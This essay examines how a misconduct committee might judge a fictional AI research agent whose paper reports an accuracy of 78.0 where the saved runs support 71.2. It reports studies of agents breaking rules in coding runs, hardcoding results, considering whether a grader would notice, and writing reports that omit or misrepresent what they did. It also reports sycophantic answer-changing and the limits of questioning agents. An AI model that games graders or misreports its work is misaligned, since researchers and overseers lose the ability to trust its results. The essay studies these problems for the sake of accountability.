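The committee questions ten copies of the agent's session. Nine reply that 78.0 came from the main evaluation, and one replies that it may have entered an estimate.

To work out how much a denial should count, let *p* be the share of runs that involve cheating and *d* the probability that a cheating agent discloses it. If honest runs never lead to an admission, the probability of cheating after no admission is:

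p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.27. Out of 1,000 runs, 200 involve cheating, and the agent discloses it in 54 of them. The other 146 and the 800 runs without cheating make 946 runs with no admission, of which 146 (15 percent) involved cheating. A denial therefore lowers the probability of cheating only from 20 to 15 percent.

| Disclosure rate (*d*) | Cheating after no admission, p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
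|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 15% | 42% | 74% |
| 0.51 | 11% | 33% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 5% | 17% |

These rates are illustrative. The first comes from Ozer and Nti's registered experiment, in which the three models clearly explained the conflict in 72 of 264 rule-breaking runs. The second is the corrected estimate from the study of 44 model versions. The third represents an agent that admits nearly everything when asked, as the agents in Ghosh's test did. All three rates come from small programming tasks, and the first two measure what agents volunteered in their reports. The values of *p* are assumptions.

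The formula also assumes that the agent can tell that it cheated. An agent that copied the wrong score by accident would deny it sincerely. In the fictional case, the harness shortened the session on Friday, leaving only the summary "five-seed accuracy 78.0, verified". The copies would probably deny inventing the number whatever happened on Thursday, so their denials are almost no evidence that it was real.

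If *p* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.27, ten independent denials would reduce the probability of cheating to about 1 percent. Denials from copies of the same session are not independent, so the calculation does not apply to them.

General assurances of honesty are also weak evidence. Ozer and Nti gave 200 written dilemmas about taking shortcuts to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it never chose the shortcut. It then broke the rules in 86 percent of its programming runs.

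### How false admissions weaken a confession

If honest runs never led to an admission, any confession would prove cheating. Let *f* be the probability that an honest agent admits to cheating anyway. The probability of cheating after an admission is then:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table keeps *p* at 0.2.

| False admission rate (*f*) | Cheating after an admission, d = 0.27 | d = 0.51 | d = 0.95 |
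|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 66% | 78% | 87% |
| 0.19 | 26% | 40% | 56% |
| 0.41 | 14% | 24% | 37% |

Mao and colleagues found the rates of 0.035 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.41 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cooney and colleagues found the rate of 0.19, which is how often Llama 3.3 70B admitted to bad habits it did not have. The results are illustrative too, because they combine these rates with disclosure rates from other models and tests.

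In the bottom left cell, a confession lowers the probability of cheating from 20 to 14 percent, because honest agents confess more often than cheating ones. A real case this extreme is unlikely, since a cheating agent would probably admit more when accused than it volunteers in a report. But in general, a confession is evidence of cheating only if *d* is greater than *f*.

The way the committee asks its questions can raise *f*. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4 to 11 percent of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34 percent when the user made false claims. The one copy that mentioned an estimate gave the committee an explanation to check, but nothing in the surviving files confirms it.

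### Can an agent act knowingly or recklessly?

The federal rule requires proof that the respondent acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. One argument for applying these terms to agents is that courts already infer the intent of corporations, which have no single mind. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes treating an AI's goals like a corporation's policies. A goal of maximizing engagement "at all costs", for example, might be evidence of recklessness or negligence. But people usually set the goal, so an instruction to beat the standard method by any means would be evidence against the person who wrote it at least as much as against the agent.

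Knowledge is the easiest of the three to apply. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) argues that attributing awareness of consequences to an artificial agent is uncontroversial if awareness means only having certain information, but that attributing desires to it is much more contested. Ozer and Nti's transcripts contain evidence of this kind of awareness. In 161 of the 467 rule-breaking runs, the agent described its own approach in its reasoning as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. In 163, it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. In 159, it recognized the conflict but produced a report that left it out or misrepresented the code. A committee that found similar notes in a researcher's notebook would probably conclude that the researcher had acted knowingly.

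Recklessness is the lowest of the three standards for people, but it may be harder to apply to an AI agent than the knowledge standard, because indifference to a risk requires an attitude as well as information. Some legal scholars would avoid this problem by judging conduct against an objective standard. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the view that such standards can support liability even when an AI agent has no intentions.

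The case against using mental terms is partly that mental states are hard to establish in a model. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to make a false statement may have come to believe it, or may produce it as a conditioned reflex, and lie detectors are not yet reliable enough to tell which. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) discusses accounts that define intent in terms of beliefs, desires and plans, but at least one of them comes from an older type of AI in which programmers could write such states down explicitly. Language models have no explicit list of intentions for an investigator to read.

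Others object that an agent cannot be guilty. Pennock, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini compare it to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage but is not morally responsible, while a parent who failed to supervise the child may be. They argue that current agents lack moral understanding and motivation, though they acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes a related legal idea, the "innocent agent", who lacks the mental capacity to form a guilty intent.

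It is also unclear who or what a finding would apply to. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) asks whether to judge the model's mental state or the human's when a person hands a controversial decision to a model. Even if the committee chose the model, it would have to decide whether the finding applied to one session, all the model's copies or a version that the developer may already have replaced.

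A third option is to make a finding about the work alone. The committee can declare the number false and require a correction without deciding whether the agent knew anything, much as a prosecutor does not have to prove any mental state for a strict liability offense.

A finding limited to the work could lose useful information, because an agent that misread a file name needs a different remedy from one that considered whether a grader would notice. The committee can keep this information by stating what the agent wrote: "The agent wrote in its reasoning that the score came from development data, and in its report it called the score a test score." Such a statement would justify auditing the agent's other papers. This is the best option for now because it uses the strongest evidence without claiming that the agent has a guilty mind. In the fictional case, the committee can't include such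 a statement because Thursday's reasoning no longer exists.

### The supervisor and the finding

*Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* lists some necessary conditions for responsibility, including control over the outcome, a duty regarding it, and the capacity to be held responsible. A supervisor has the duty and the capacity but may not have controlled a particular step. In the fictional case, the supervisor did control whether to submit the paper.

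Under the federal rule, the committee would have to prove that the supervisor was at least reckless. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) argue that anyone who uses generative AI without checking its output for fabrication, falsification or plagiarism is reckless, because its tendency to make things up is well known. This probably goes too far, because knowing that AI makes mistakes in general may not meet the Office of Research Integrity's test, which requires that the risk be known in the particular circumstances. Resnik and Hosseini acknowledge that findings based on recklessness alone have been rare. With Pennock, they call a misconduct charge over an agent's actions unprecedented and ask for guidance on how reckless use differs from negligent use.

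Another objection is that institutions do not usually hold lab heads fully responsible for misconduct by their students. Pennock and his co-authors sympathize with this objection, but reply that otherwise nobody would be responsible when an agent commits misconduct. That is a good reason to make someone correct the paper, but it does not prove that the person was reckless.

The case for recklessness would be weak without the graduate student's email. In it, the student told the supervisor about a specific problem with the headline number. The supervisor could have checked the results files in a few minutes, but he relied on the agent's assurance instead. The committee considers his claim of honest error but finds it more likely than not that he was indifferent to a risk he knew about.

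| Question | Fictional committee's finding |
|---|---|
| Is the claim false? | Yes. The saved runs support 71.2 percent, and the journal should correct the paper |
| How did the number arise? | Undetermined. The committee has not established fabrication |
| Did the agent know? | No finding, because its reasoning from Thursday is missing |
| Did the supervisor commit misconduct? | Yes. He recklessly reported a falsified result |

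The committee can find falsification without knowing where 78.0 came from. The draft originally contained the right result, 71.2, and the published paper has 78.0 in its place, which misrepresents the research. Publishing 78.0 after a colleague could not find it in the results was also a significant departure from accepted practice.

### What journals and conferences require

Publishers mostly ask authors to disclose their use of AI and accept responsibility for it, not to submit logs. The table compares the NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026 policies with ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for 2027 and the CAISc 2026 *Call For Papers*. NeurIPS and ICLR are machine learning conferences, and CAISc is a conference for research by AI systems.

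| Policy | What authors must report | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | Use of a language model in the method, if it is important, original or non-standard | The authors |
| ICLR 2026 | Any use of a language model | The authors, including at least one human even if AI did all the research |
| ICLR 2027 | A mandatory section covering listed tasks, such as designing experiments and interpreting results | The authors, including for falsehoods that AI produced |
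| CAISc 2026 | The models, their roles and autonomy, related "artifacts", and each human intervention | An AI may be the primary author, and a checklist covers accountability |

ICLR does not ask for an execution log in either policy. CAISc comes closest by requesting artifacts, but its call for papers does not specify that these must include a log.

Disclosure rules also differ in emphasis. According to *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), the Association for Computing Machinery no longer requires authors to disclose help with writing, but still requires disclosure when AI contributes to methods, data, coding or analysis. By contrast, NeurIPS (2026) requires submissions to its position paper track to be substantially human-written. The ACM approach is more useful for an inquiry like this one, because knowing who edited the prose doesn't help establish where the figure of 78.0 came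 from.

*Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) forbids assigning authorship or accountability to AI. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that an AI cannot answer for a paper but argues that scientific authorship does not require that ability. Even if Levy is right, an inquiry needs someone who can explain and correct the work.

The *AI usage policy* for ISMIR 2026, a music information retrieval conference, reserves the right to investigate compliance at any time, even after publication. Such an investigation can establish little if the records have expired. The fictional supervisor could have disclosed the agent's role, accepted full responsibility and submitted the paper to ICLR even though a day of the log was missing. Journals and conferences could prevent this by requiring authors to keep the complete log for several years and submit a fingerprint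 of it with the paper. Honest authors would have to do little more than store the log.
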